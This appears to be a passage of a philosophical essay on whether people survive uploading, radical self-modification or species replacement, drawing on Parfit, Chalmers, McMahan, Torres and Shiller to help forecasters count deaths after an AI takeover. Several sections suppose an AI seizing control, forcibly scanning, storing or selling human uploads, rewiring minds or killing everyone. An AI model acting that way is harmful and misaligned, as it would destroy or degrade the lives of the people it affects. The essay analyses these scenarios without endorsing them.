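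A critic could say that one of the operations killed Dave. The engineers could then split that month's work into smaller steps, and the critic would eventually have to say that replacing a single neuron can kill a person. Alternatively, survival might come in degrees, so that Dave fades out over the 100 months, much as a heap of sand stops being a heap if someone removes it grain by grain. Chalmers replies that our brains replace their matter over the years, and we don't think this is slowly killing us. If Dave is conscious throughout, there is also a single stream of consciousness, which Chalmers regards as an extremely strong reason to think the same person is there.

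Chalmers then imagines speeding the process up. If Dave can survive an upload that takes years, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive one that takes hours, minutes or seconds. At the limit, the whole brain is replaced at once, which is destructive uploading. The duplication argument made this look like death. The two arguments can't both be sound, and Chalmers isn't sure which one fails. He leans towards optimism but would hesitate before uploading destructively. He is reasonably confident that he would survive gradual uploading.

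Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, reject this preference for gradual replacement. As Weber reconstructs their argument, replacing 1,000 neurons a second would take about 1,000 days, and there is no plausible speed between that and instant replacement at which the person would stop surviving. On this argument, instant replacement is also no different in principle from building a copy somewhere else, because an artificial neuron never sits in exactly the same place as the one it replaces. The gap is a few microns for a replacement and might be light-years for a copy, but distance alone shouldn't determine whether the person survives.

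Weber answers by comparing brains with cars. If mechanics replace your car's parts a few at a time over the years, you still have the same car. If they throw away every part overnight and build the same model from new ones, you have a new car. He argues that a lasting object has to cause its own later states. A new part can help do this after working alongside the old parts for a while, but if every part is new, the old object doesn't cause the later states.

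His toy model is an object with 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become established. If engineers replace one part per unit, 97 parts are established after ten units. If they replace five per unit, 85 are, and if they replace ten, 70 are. If they replace all the parts at once, none are. So the speed of replacement matters only relative to the time a part takes to become established. Nobody knows how long that would be for an artificial neuron. If it were a fraction of a second, an upload that took an hour might be as safe as one that took a decade.

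Weber accepts that there must be either a sharp cut-off or a range of speeds at which it is indeterminate whether the person survives. He thinks we already accept the same for cars and trees. Chalmers is more cautious about such comparisons, because the question of whether you are about to die does not seem to be just about words, unlike the question of whether a rebuilt ship is the same ship.

Even if Weber is right, gradual uploading only gets a person safely into the first machine. Part of uploading's appeal, as Olson describes it, is that a person whose hardware fails could move electronically to another computer. By Weber's standard, that move is a scan and a copy. Someone who had spent three years uploading safely could die the first time an engineer moved her to a new server, unless the engineer replaced the old server piece by piece.

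An AI that barely cared about people might not upload them gradually. Greenblatt thinks the main drawback to the AI of keeping people as uploads is the delay while it rounds them up and scans them, which he expects to be short, probably less than a year. Three years of careful, gradual replacement would be a much longer delay. A very capable AI could perhaps do it far faster, but most uploads in takeover scenarios may well be made by scanning, the method that leaves a person's survival most in doubt.

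### Would the upload feel anything?

All of this assumes that the upload is conscious. If it isn't, the psychological view is much less reassuring. A program would store Ada's memories and describe them in fond terms, but nobody would experience them. Chalmers says that if an unconscious upload is all that remains of him, then arguably he does not exist at all.

Some philosophers think that consciousness is essentially biological, so no computer could have it. Functionalists think it depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Chalmers is closer to the functionalists, and he argues for their side with a case of gradual uploading, in which artificial neurons replace those of a man called Dave one at a time. Each does exactly what the old one did, so Dave's behaviour can't change, and he will go on saying that he sees red. If the finished upload feels nothing,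 his consciousness must have either vanished at some step or faded along the way. It is hard to believe that replacing one neuron could end it. If it faded, there was a time when Dave saw only in grey, say, while he sincerely described the colours of a sunset and noticed nothing wrong. Chalmers finds that implausible too, and concludes that Dave's consciousness most likely stays.

The argument is good but not conclusive. It assumes that a computer can reproduce everything important that a neuron does, which may be false. The set-up also guarantees that Dave will never complain, so the fact that he doesn't is no evidence that he is still conscious. Someone who believes that consciousness needs living cells will say that Dave could be badly wrong about his own mind.

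Chalmers predicts that the doubt will fade in practice, because few people will believe that their uploaded friends have no conscious experience. He is probably right, but people would be just as convinced if their friends felt nothing. An AI that ran eight billion uploads could also get cheerful reports from all of them whether or not they felt anything.

Gäb thinks the dying patient should probably take the upload anyway, since the patient has nothing to lose. This advice doesn't extend to healthy people, who would be risking their lives. Uploading may be risky even for the patient, because a conscious upload could end up with an owner who treats it badly.

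### What philosophers think

The PhilPapers survey put these questions to professional philosophers in October and November 2020. Its organisers invited 7,685 of them, mostly at universities in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. The question on uploading described it as "brain replaced by digital emulation" and offered "survival" or "death" as answers. About a thousand people answered that question.

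| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Mind uploading | Survival 27.5%, death 54.2%, other 18.4% |
| Teletransporter, with new matter | Survival 35.2%, death 40.1%, other 24.8% |
| Personal identity | Psychological view 43.7%, biological view 19.1%, further-fact view 14.9%, other 26.6% |

The figures include people who only lean towards an answer, and those for personal identity add up to more than 100% because respondents could choose several views. Many of the people who answered the uploading question had volunteered for extra questions. They probably didn't distort the result much, because it was similar among people who were randomly assigned the question as part of their required set.

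The psychological view was the most popular theory, yet most respondents thought that uploading is death. The narrow version of the view could partly explain this. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 survey, which didn't ask about uploading, 67% of those who favoured a psychological view thought that people survive the teletransporter and 22% thought that they die. The split was 12% to 70% among those who favoured a biological view, and 33% to 47% among those who favoured a further-fact view.

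Doubts about consciousness may explain why fewer philosophers in the 2020 survey thought a person would survive uploading than thought a person would survive the teletransporter. The traveller on Mars has a biological brain, so hardly anyone would doubt that he is conscious. Asked which beings are conscious, 39.2% of respondents accepted that some future AI systems will be, and 26.8% rejected it. Philosophers who expected conscious AI were more likely to think that people survive uploading.

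The question's wording makes these results hard to use. "Brain replaced by digital emulation" could describe a brain that technicians slice up on a table or one that robots replace over three years, and a philosopher might well answer differently for each. The sample also leans heavily towards the analytic tradition, and fewer than a quarter of the people invited took part. The poll does show that professional philosophers have reached no consensus, and that someone who says uploading is obviously survival, or obviously death, is ignoring a lot of informed disagreement. But it can't show who is right, and a forecaster can't treat the 54.2% of respondents who chose death as a 54.2% chance that an uploaded person has died.

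### Stored, delayed and multiple copies

Greenblatt suggested that an AI might keep people to trade with aliens. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the traditional concept of death "gets dodgy" in such cases. For example, the AI might sell several copies of you, you might not start running until billions of years from now in an alien zoo, or the aliens might distort your mind before restoring you. Soares thought most versions of the plan would involve a step that most people would call death.

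His questions are easy to answer on the biological view and the narrow psychological view, but harder on the other theories. On those two views, Ada died when the scan destroyed her brain and body, and nothing anyone does with the file can change that.

The no-branching rule implies that Ada survives if the AI sells one copy of her but dies if it sells two, which is absurd. On Parfit's view, ten copies are no worse for her than one, provided that the buyers treat them well. If the AI sold ten copies of each of the eight billion people on Earth, a forecaster who counted running minds would get eighty billion, although at most eight billion people could have survived and, under the no-branching rule, none would have.

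Delay seems to matter less. Parfit's traveller was unconscious for about an hour, and if a person can survive being rebuilt from a record after an hour, it is hard to see why they couldn't after a billion years. Parfit also mentions a gold watch that lay in pieces on a repairer's shelf for a month. People could disagree about whether the watch existed during that month, but it was the same watch once the repairer put it back together. Ada's case is harder because the AI has only a description of her parts, not the parts themselves. Chalmers similarly distinguishes between reviving a frozen brain, which he compares to waking someone from a long coma, and making an upload from it, which is survival only if ordinary uploading is.

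Olson has a story about old scans that makes the wide view look worse. Two societies each own a scan of Wittgenstein's brain from shortly before his death in 1951. The British want to question a replica, because they think the man himself has suffered enough, while the Austrians want the man himself, to attract foreign visitors. But both would have to load the same scan in the same way, so if this brings Wittgenstein back for the Austrians, it brings him back for the British too. Olson thinks this can't be right, since an original and a copy are different things. A defender of the wide view could accept that the British can't have what they want, but would then have to explain how there came to be two Wittgensteins.

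Distortion raises the question of how much a person can change and still be the same person, which arises for living people too. When a living person changes over forty years, the person at each stage remembers the stage before. But if aliens edit Ada's scan and then run it, the change happens to a file and nobody lives through it, so there is no chain of small steps like the one that made gradual replacement look safe. If they also run an unedited copy, then under a closest-continuer theory that copy would presumably be Ada and the edited one somebody new.

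A scan of Ada that nobody ever runs doesn't count as survival on either the psychological or the biological view, because it has no thoughts and no living body. Greenblatt agreed, in the discussion under his notes, that uploads which stay paused for ever count as death. He expects few such cases, because running some uploads would take so few resources that an AI with any motive to run them would do so.

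However, "for ever" is difficult to use in a forecast. Suppose that by the end of Greenblatt's 300-year limit every human is a stored file. On the wide view, whether they are dead depends on whether anyone will run the files in the next few billion years. If the AI eventually deletes the files unused, Ada clearly did not survive, but it will be unclear whether she died when she was scanned or when her file was deleted.

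## How much can a person change and still have survived?

Uploading keeps a person's memories, character and aims but replaces the body. Radical self-modification can keep the same living body while gradually replacing the memories, character and aims. Someone who holds the psychological view might therefore be confident that she would survive uploading but unsure whether she would survive fifty years of self-improvement. On the biological view, she would survive any amount of self-improvement that left the organism alive, even if she no longer cared about anything she cares about now.

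The argument for gradual uploading does not show that a person survives radical self-modification, because it relied on the man who came out of the last operation being just like the man who went in for the first. A person who modifies herself radically ends up like someone else, and she usually intends to.

### Connections and chains

Parfit counts a direct psychological connection between two times in a life whenever someone remembers an earlier experience, acts on an earlier intention, or still has a belief, desire or trait from before. He builds two terms on this:

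- *Connectedness* is the holding of direct connections, and it comes in degrees. It is *strong* if, over any day, at least half as many connections hold as hold over a day in the life of nearly every actual person.
- *Continuity* is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

Parfit needs the chains because people forget. He remembers very little of any given day twenty years ago, so he is not strongly connected to the man he was then. But he is strongly connected to the man he was yesterday, who was strongly connected to the man he was the day before, and so on back through the twenty years.

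Suppose a woman called Ruth has an operation to improve herself every New Year's Day for thirty years. Each operation keeps 90% of her psychological connections and replaces the rest with new memories, tastes and aims. If nothing else about her changes and every connection is equally likely to be replaced, the share of her original connections left after *n* operations is 0.9 to the power *n*.

| Operations so far | Original connections remaining | Connections kept in the latest operation |
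|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 7 | 48% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 90% |
| 30 | 4% | 90% |

If survival needs only the chain, Ruth survives, because no single operation comes close to breaking it. She would also survive a hundred operations, after which about one in 38,000 of her original connections would remain. Parfit thinks there might be several thousand connections between one day and the next, so she would probably have none left from before the first operation.

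If survival requires strong direct connections to the original woman, Ruth dies at the seventh operation, although it changes her no more than the sixth did. This can't be right as an account of identity, because Ruth at the start would be the same person as Ruth after six operations (53%), and Ruth after six would be the same person as Ruth after twelve (53% again), but Ruth at the start would not be the same person as Ruth after twelve (28%). The test also implies that most middle-aged people have already died at least once.

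The chain test, by contrast, is too easy to pass. Parfit describes a range of operations in which surgeons replace some of your cells with ones modelled on Greta Garbo's at thirty. After the mildest, you wake up with a liking for acting and a few of her memories. In the most extreme, the surgeons destroy your brain and body and build a replica of Garbo, who clearly isn't you. Each operation happens in one go. Suppose instead that the surgeons worked in stages, with an invented film star as their model, and replaced a tenth of your connections each day. After sixty days, about 0.2% of the original connections would remain, but the chain would be intact, so the film star would be you on the wide psychological view.

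The threshold of one half is also lenient. An AI that kept 53% of someone's connections each day would reduce her to Ruth's 4% in five days without breaking the chain.

### Survival by degrees

Parfit takes the Garbo cases to show that identity is the wrong thing to ask about. It is hard to believe that a few more cells could make the difference between your living and dying, so he concludes that in the middle of the range the question "Will it be me?" has no answer, and that there is nothing more to find out. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) compares people with nations. Once we know how far a people and its political system carried on after the Norman Conquest, we don't need to ask separately whether the nation survived.

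Parfit, in *Personal Identity*, imagines beings with everlasting bodies whose memories fade and whose plans and characters gradually change. They have some reason to call themselves immortal, because their lives are psychologically continuous throughout. He thinks they would do better to use "I" only for the part of their lives to which they are closely connected, and to call the rest earlier and later selves. On his view, the speaker decides where one self ends, and a different choice would not be a mistake. Someone could accurately describe the person she will be in thirty years as "hardly one of my future selves".

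Ruth could also care less about that woman than about herself next week. In *Personal Identity and Rationality*, Parfit (1982) argues that this isn't irrational, even if all of Ruth's future is equally hers. In one sense all relatives are equally relatives, and the birds outside his window are literally his relatives, but this gives him no reason to leave them as much money as his children. He would discount the future according to how weak the connections are, not how far off it is. Most of us have little reason to discount the next five years on these grounds, but Ruth has more because she will have lost 41% of her connections by then.

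A forecaster who accepts all this can describe Ruth's case completely by saying that 4% remains. To count deaths, however, the forecaster must class each case as survival or death, which requires a cut-off. Parfit does not object to stipulating one, but he thinks it would be irrational to regard a case just inside it as no worse than ordinary survival and one just outside it as no better than ordinary death.

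The 4% figure is rough because it depends on which connections the engineers replace. If they always replaced the oldest, none of the originals would remain after ten operations. If they rewrote the same tenth of her mind every year, 90% would remain after thirty years. The figure also gives every connection equal weight, so a lifelong love counts for no more than a taste for marmalade. According to *Persons in Prospect*, Parfit gives more weight in *Reasons and Persons* to features that are distinctive of a person or that she values in herself. On that view, Ruth could change a great deal and lose little if she told the engineers to leave those features alone.

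She need not worry even if she loses some of what makes her distinctive. In his early paper, Parfit considers two people who merge into one, so that some of their tastes and desires cancel out. He remarks that many people welcome treatments that change their characters and desires, and that "only the very self-satisfied would think of this as death".

### Rival accounts

The philosopher Jeff McMahan separates whether a person survives from how much she has at stake. On his "embodied mind" view, a person can remain the same individual even when her psychological links to the future are very weak (McKerlie 2005, a review of McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing*). So Ruth presumably survives all thirty operations, as long as her brain keeps supporting the same consciousness, but at the start she has only a weak interest in what happens at the end. In *It Might Have Been!*, McMahan argues that the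 strength of a person's interest in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit and on how closely she is now related to her future self. That relation consists of memory, character, beliefs, desires and intentions, and it has to rest on the continuity of the relevant parts of her brain. If we simply multiply the size of the benefit by the closeness of the relation, which is cruder than anything McMahan proposes, a benefit worth 100 to the final Ruth is worth about 4 to Ruth when she is deciding whether to begin.

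McMahan supports this with a case he calls The Cure, in which the only treatment for a patient's fatal disease causes total, permanent amnesia and a radical change of character. He expects us to feel that the patient has no strong interest in the life that would follow. If he is right, an AI that changed somebody this thoroughly would harm her nearly as much as if it had killed her, even though she survived. The same reasoning applies to people who choose the change, because consenting to it does not connect them any more closely to the person who wakes up.

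His account has the awkward consequence that if Ruth died the night before her first operation, her death would be a smaller misfortune for her than the same death for a neighbour who did not plan to change herself, even if equally good lives lay ahead of them. McMahan does not conclude that killing Ruth would be less wrong, since he thinks it is equally wrong to kill any self-conscious, fully competent person.

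McMahan also describes a case that suggests the opposite. Over forty hours, a process reconfigures a conscious woman's brain until she has a full set of false memories and an entirely different character. Immediately afterwards, someone will torture her body. McMahan thinks it is rational for her to fear the torture, although no psychological connection will remain by then. He suggests that our concern about future suffering may depend less on these connections than our concern about future goods does. If so, a person whom an AI has rewired could lose almost everything she had to look forward to and still be the one who suffers if the AI mistreats her.

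Marya Schechtman thinks philosophers of identity have been asking the wrong question. Metapsychology's review of *The Constitution of Selves* explains her distinction between reidentification (whether a later person is the same one as an earlier person) and characterization (what makes someone the person she is). Schechtman holds that survival and concern for one's own future are matters of characterization. In her view, people make themselves who they are by understanding their lives as a story, which they must be able to explain and which must broadly fit the facts. On this account, Ruth survives, whatever the percentages, if the woman at the end can make sense of the thirty operations as episodes in her own life.

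Schechtman later decided that a story wasn't enough. In *Empathic access* (2001) she argues that continuity theories and narrative theories both leave out empathic access, which is roughly the ability to recall an earlier outlook from the inside and still feel some sympathy with it. The final Ruth may have a flawless record of the first Ruth's life but hardly be moved by her concerns. She would then lack empathic access even though she has the story.

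Mackenzie (2010) argues that Schechtman's narrative account puts overly restrictive constraints on a person's story, partly on the evidence of people whose mental illness breaks up their sense of themselves. These people suffer badly from this, but they are plainly still alive. Schechtman has since loosened the account. In niin & näin's *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, an interview about her 2014 book, she compares identity to a piece of music that unfolds over time. On this version, a person needs no skill at telling stories.

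Nicholas Agar thinks most people would be unwise to do what Ruth does. He argues against radical enhancement, which would take human abilities far beyond their present limits. John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), explains that Agar claims only that such enhancement *could* destroy a person's identity and that we should avoid the risk. Agar's argument is about how people remember their own lives. Each time they recall something, they reconstruct it from a rough outline, using the knowledge and interests they have at the time. Danaher was pleased to have cycled 120 kilometres on the morning he wrote, but a radically enhanced Danaher would find the ride too trivial to be worth remembering.

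This is a weak argument about survival. Few adults bother to remember how they did in a school spelling test, and no one thinks the child they were has died. Agar is more persuasive about what a person has reason to want. *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (Agar 2014) gives the example of a lifelong love of Jane Austen, whose novels matter to us because of what we learn from them about human beings. If someone loves these novels, a future in which she has no use for them is worth less to her, even if she survives into it.

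Danaher suggested that enhancement might be safe if it came gradually, as Ruth's does. Agar replies that gradual dementia is less frightening than sudden dementia, but you would still try to prevent it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks any change is acceptable if it happens in small steps. It doesn't show that the end result is bad in Ruth's case, because her operations add abilities, while dementia takes them away. Agar also allows that a risk to identity can be worth taking to avoid a greater risk of death, just as it makes sense to jump from a car heading for a cliff.

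### Is an "extremely different person" dead?

Under Greenblatt's rule for Redwood Research, turning someone into "an extremely different person" counts as death only if they didn't give informed consent. Suppose Ruth consents to thirty operations that change her this much, and an AI performs the same operations on Naomi, who started out exactly like Ruth, against her will. By this rule Ruth is alive at the end and Naomi is dead, although the two women are then alike in nearly every respect.

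The table compares what the accounts imply for the two women and for someone who chooses to go through the whole change in a single night. It assumes that the organism stays alive and conscious.

| Account | Ruth: yearly, chosen | Naomi: yearly, imposed | Overnight, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological view | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Chain, any cause | Survives | Survives | Dies |
| Chain, normal cause only | Unclear | Dies, if the changes are radical enough | Unclear |
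| Strong direct connections | Dies in year 7 | Dies in year 7 | Dies |
| Survival by degrees | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Schechtman | Depends on her story | Depends, but a harder story to own | Depends on her story |
| McMahan | Survives, with a weak interest in the outcome | The same | The same |
| Agar | Identity at risk | Identity at risk | Identity at risk |
| Greenblatt's rule | Survives | Dies | Survives |

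Part of the trouble is that "different person" has two meanings. Parfit notes that when we say a man is no longer the same person after his accident, we mean that the same individual has a different character. People often become different in that sense through marriage, and they are still the same individuals. If Greenblatt means that Naomi's body now belongs to another individual, "death" is literally correct, but it is hard to see how signed consent could have prevented it. If he means that she has changed enormously, consent may well matter to how bad that is, but she is still alive.

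The narrow psychological view, which Parfit states in terms of normal causes, is the theory closest to Greenblatt's rule. Parfit says that on this view, a radical change of character preserves continuity if the person brought it about deliberately, or if it came from growing older or from certain kinds of experience. Radical, unwanted changes that someone makes by tampering directly with the brain do not preserve it. This fits Naomi's case but doesn't settle Ruth's, because Ruth wanted her changes and got them by the same kind of tampering. Greenblatt can't easily adopt this theory anyway, since it implies that destructive uploading kills even people who choose it.

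The theory also treats unwanted but natural changes as harmless, which his wording doesn't clearly do. Nobody gives informed consent to the way three hundred years of ordinary life would change them. Read very literally, his footnote could count a woman as dead if an AI kept her healthy and left her alone for so long that she gradually became quite unlike her former self, though he presumably doesn't intend this.

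A better defence begins with Parfit's list of direct connections, which includes the link between an intention and the act that carries it out. The earlier Ruth set out to acquire her new character and the earlier Naomi didn't, so Ruth has a connection to her past that Naomi lacks. If all connections count equally, one intention among thousands hardly matters. But if the connections a person values count for more, the wish to become a certain kind of person could be among the most important she has. A concert pianist of forty may have little in common with the eight-year-old who resolved to become one, but we still think of her as the same person, who achieved what she set out to do.

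Christine Korsgaard's reply to Parfit, *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, supports this. She grants for argument's sake that no deep fact makes her the same subject of experiences as the future occupant of her body. She holds that she still has practical, not metaphysical, reasons to regard that occupant as the same rational agent, because people have to act and make plans as well as have experiences. On this view, Ruth's operations are part of what she is doing with her life, whereas Naomi's end what she was doing and leave her body to someone with other plans.

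*Personal identity and practical reason* (Anomaly, 2008) argues that Kantian replies of this kind fail. Even if they succeed, they may be of little use to forecasters. Ruth has practical reasons to treat her future as her own, because otherwise she couldn't plan it. A forecaster counting survivors isn't planning Ruth's life and needs some other reason to count her.

Continuity of aims can also occur without survival. A woman who founds a school may leave instructions that keep it serving her aims long after she dies. To avoid counting this as survival, the defence has to add that the same brain or the same stream of consciousness must continue, a condition Naomi meets as well as Ruth does.

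People can also lose their aims without any interference. Parfit's 1973 paper describes a young Russian socialist of the nineteenth century who will one day inherit large estates and means to give the land to the peasants. He expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife's consent can revoke, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Schechtman uses this story against the continuity theory, as Beck explains in *Going Narrative*, because the chain from the young man to the cynical landowner is unbroken. The story is just as much a problem for the defence of Greenblatt's rule. If a change that goes against a person's deepest aims kills her, then the socialist dies when he loses his ideals in middle age, and many other people die in the same way.

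The asymmetry may feel natural less because of consent than because people mostly choose changes they regard as improvements. The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"* discusses Kevin Tobia's finding that judgements of identity depend on the direction of a change as well as its size. People may accept that someone is still the same person after a very large improvement and doubt it after a smaller change for the worse. Consent and improvement are separate if an AI cures a violent man of his cruelty without asking him, or if a kind woman knowingly takes a drug that makes her cruel. If Tobia's pattern holds, people will be more willing to say that the man is still himself than that the woman is. Greenblatt's rule would give the opposite result if both changes were extreme.

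The appeal to a person's own aims works much better if Ruth settled on her final character before the first operation, because the last one then carries out an intention she had at the start. If she instead decided each year what to change next, each woman chose only her immediate successor. The woman who chose the twentieth operation had about 14% of the original connections, and her aims may have been ones that the first Ruth would have found repellent. Greenblatt's rule would accept either history as long as each decision was informed.

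## Does humanity survive if its descendants are no longer human?

Ruth's thirty operations changed only her, but if everybody did the same and also edited their children's genes, *Homo sapiens* might disappear without anyone being killed. Biologists are familiar with something similar, because species often end by turning into other species.

### Ending with heirs and without them

*Closing the gap between palaeontological and neontological speciation and extinction rate estimates* describes four ways in which species begin and end:

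- *Budding*: a new species splits off and the old one carries on.
- *Bifurcation*: one species splits into two new ones, and the old one becomes extinct.
- *Anagenetic speciation*: a whole lineage changes until it is a new species, and the old one becomes extinct.
- *Extinction without replacement*: a species dies out and leaves no descendants.

If settlers on Mars became a separate species while people on Earth stayed as they are, that would be budding. If everyone on Earth edited their children's genes for 500 years, until nobody alive could have had children with a person of today, that would be anagenetic speciation. *Homo sapiens* would then be extinct, even if everyone had died of old age. A plague that killed everyone would cause extinction without replacement.

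Biologists call it pseudoextinction when a species disappears by changing into another. According to *Forty years later*, a paper on the five great mass extinctions, the fossil record is probably full of such cases. Palaeontologists sort most fossils into named groups by shape, so a lineage can live on after it has changed enough to get a new name. Nobody alive at the time would have noticed the old species ending, and the date of its end depends partly on where palaeontologists draw the line.

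Under the rule for bifurcation, a species survives if a branch buds off it but not if it splits into two new species. This resembles the no-branching rule, which seemed absurd when it determined whether Ada was alive or dead. Biologists can accept the bifurcation rule because it is largely a convention about names, and no animal is worse off for it.

Biological categories are less helpful for uploads and AIs, since neither is born. An upload is made from a scan, and an AI is designed. Biology shows that a species can end without a catastrophe, but it doesn't settle whether a program can be an heir.

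### Torres's kinds of extinction

The philosopher Émile Torres classifies human extinction by what comes after it. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, counts at least six kinds and defines three of them:

- *Terminal extinction*: our species dies out for ever.
- *Final extinction*: our species dies out for ever and no successors take our place.
- *Normative extinction*: we have successors, but they lack something that successors ought to have, such as consciousness.

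Torres illustrates terminal extinction with the dinosaurs and the dodo. Birds are descended from dinosaurs, but the dodo left no descendants, so only the dodo's extinction could also be called final.

Terminal extinction is permanent biological extinction. Final extinction is harder to match with the terms used so far, because Torres counts anything that comes after us and takes our place as a successor, even if it doesn't descend from us. If an AI killed everyone and turned the planet into paperclips, it would be our successor, so this would be terminal extinction but not final extinction. It would also be normative extinction, at least for anyone who thinks that making paperclips for ever is worthless.

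Torres also separates Going Extinct, the process in which people may suffer and die, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) illustrates the distinction with Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the first war, because the second war would also prevent all the lives that could have followed.

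Parfit's argument depends on humanity leaving no heirs. If an AI killed everyone and then founded a happy civilisation, Going Extinct would be as terrible as in his second war, but much of the future's value might remain. In the case of the 500 years of gene editing, Going Extinct might not be bad at all, and anyone who objected would have to object to the absence of *Homo sapiens* itself.

This ambiguity is Torres's main complaint about current debates. Two people can both say they oppose human extinction even though one wants to preserve our species and the other wants something better to replace it. Torres calls the second person a pro-extinctionist, and in October 2025 issued a *Call for Abstracts* (Torres, 2025) on the spread of such views in Silicon Valley.

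Torres is right about the ambiguity, but the label covers people with very different wishes. Bostrom's claim that becoming another species need not be a catastrophe is far from wanting *Homo sapiens* gone. Torres argues that our species probably wouldn't survive in a world run by posthumans, which would make the difference matter less. But that is a prediction about how posthumans would behave, and Torres also allows that they might keep us in pens or as pets.

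### Four answers

People have proposed at least four definitions of humanity's survival: the continuation of our species, of any descendants of humans, of successors whom humans deliberately chose, or of any intelligent or morally valuable civilisation from Earth. The table shows whether humanity survives under each definition.

| Future | *Homo sapiens* only | Any descendants | Chosen successors | Civilisation from Earth |
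|---|---|---|---|---|
| People choose to engineer their children into a new species | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People build conscious AIs to succeed them and stop having children | No | Only if AIs count as descendants | Yes | Yes |
| An AI uploads everyone by force, and they never come to accept it | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| An AI kills everyone and founds a happy, conscious civilisation | No | No | No | Yes |
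| An AI without feelings kills everyone and makes paperclips | No | No | No | Only if intelligence is enough |
| A virus permanently removes everyone's ability to reason | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

The last case comes from Finneron-Burns's *'Humanity'*. She thinks humanity would have ended in that case even though the species had not. She thinks the same if a catastrophe leaves one man and one woman who can't rebuild the population, or if everyone's life becomes wretched. For her, humanity means human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. The bodies are necessary, so humanity would also end if uploads or AIs replaced us, even if they could do everything we can.

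### Why human bodies might matter

Finneron-Burns accepts that anyone who thinks human survival requires bodies has to explain what is so special about them. She borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's answer that it may matter to us whether humans or robots write the symphonies, because we feel kinship with our own kind, even though it makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos. Similarly, parents go to a school concert because their own children are playing, even if they could hear better violinists elsewhere.

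In *A good exit*, Handfield also thinks that the main reasons to prolong our species are partial, meaning they come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects that the impartial reasons will eventually favour a quicker end.

Hardly anyone thinks it wrong for parents to care most about their own children, so attachment to one's own species need not be a bias like favouring one's own sex or race. A more serious objection than the charge of bias is that kinship doesn't follow the boundaries of the species. A widow might feel much closer to her husband's upload than to a stranger with a human body. If kinship is what matters, she has a reason to count the upload as one of us.

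Finneron-Burns also considers *Homo sapiens* evolving into another species of *Homo*. She presumes that most scholars of existential risk would see nothing especially bad in this, and takes this as a sign that people don't really care about the species itself. She adds that the new species would probably have higher abilities because of how evolution works. But evolution favours whatever traits leave more offspring, which need not be higher abilities, and one of her examples, taken from Bostrom, is a humanity that evolves to be numerous and unintelligent.

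### Descent

The best argument for counting every descendant is that species boundaries are a poor guide to what matters. In a 2013 passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, Bostrom wrote that there is no reason to think the biological concept of a species "tracks what we have reason to value". Some earlier species of *Homo* presumably ended by turning into us, and nobody regards that as a disaster. Descent is also a matter of fact, at least where births are concerned, so establishing it doesn't require a moral judgement.

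For the same reason, the definition places no condition on what the descendants are like. An AI that had taken over could breed people for docility until, after a hundred generations, they were about as capable as dogs. Humanity would still count as having survived, though in a form that almost no one would have wanted.

One participant in an online discussion of AI "doom" had a more demanding idea of descent. They wanted the distant future to belong to beings who were in some sense descended from humanity and shared at least some of their values, such as love, joy, curiosity and creativity. They imagined that if they sat down with a human from 10,000 years ago, the two would disagree about a lot, but the visitor would probably think the participant was an okay person, and they hoped the same would be true of whoever follows us.

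This rules out the spaniels, except perhaps the more curious ones. But an AI that had learned from human books might share more of our values than the spaniels do. Anyone who still prefers the spaniels must think that ancestry matters for its own sake, since preferring the AI would mean no longer treating descent as necessary for survival.

### Choosing a replacement

In a 2024 exchange with the Forecasting Research Institute, Greenblatt said that he counts humanity's chosen successors as human even if they aren't biologically human. His examples were emulated minds and further modifications. On this approach, successors count as humanity's heirs because we chose them.

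In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that constructing beings with a mix of human and non-human qualities, such as intelligent robots, could give our own lives more meaning. This is partly because they could provide a "collective afterlife", a set of human-like lives that go on after ours have ended.

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) argues that we should engineer our own extinction to make room for artificial creatures with better lives. Shiller assumes that we will be able to build minds with every morally relevant feature of our own, including consciousness, and that leaving out our vices will be comparatively easy.

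Shiller starts from a claim most people accept: we shouldn't enrich ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. This is hard to explain because our choices affect who will be born. If we wreck the climate, the people who live with the results would not otherwise have existed, so we haven't made them worse off. Shiller argues that if doing so is still wrong, it must be because we chose a future with less well-being over one with more. But then we also have a reason to choose a future with more well-being whenever we would give up comparatively little. Artificial creatures could have much better lives than humans and use fewer resources, so he concludes that we should make them instead of more humans.

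Under Shiller's proposal, humans would have fewer children, or none, and the last of them would have each other and their artificial progeny for company. Nobody would be forced to do anything or have to die early. Shiller calls the plan the "good and decent thing" for us to do as a species, but he doesn't say that we are obliged to do it or that anyone should lose the right to have children.

He answers three objections:

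- *Our imperfections make life richer.* Shiller replies that we could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections are good for them, and that we are unlikely to have exactly the right ones already.
- *We could improve humans instead.* He thinks it would probably be easier to start from scratch, and human bodies would still need a great deal of food and space.
- *Humans add to the world's diversity.* He replies that artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, and that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

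The last reply is a bigger concession than it seems, because Shiller's programme would not cause biological extinction if a few thousand people went on living in those communities.

His assumption about vices also comes close to assuming that AI will be easy to align, which people who worry about AI takeover deny. If Handfield is right about our attachments, the loss to us may not be small. Many people want human grandchildren, and some would feel that their work had lost its point if no humans would benefit from it. Shiller could answer that artificial grandchildren would do just as well, as Danaher's argument suggests, but some people would not be persuaded.

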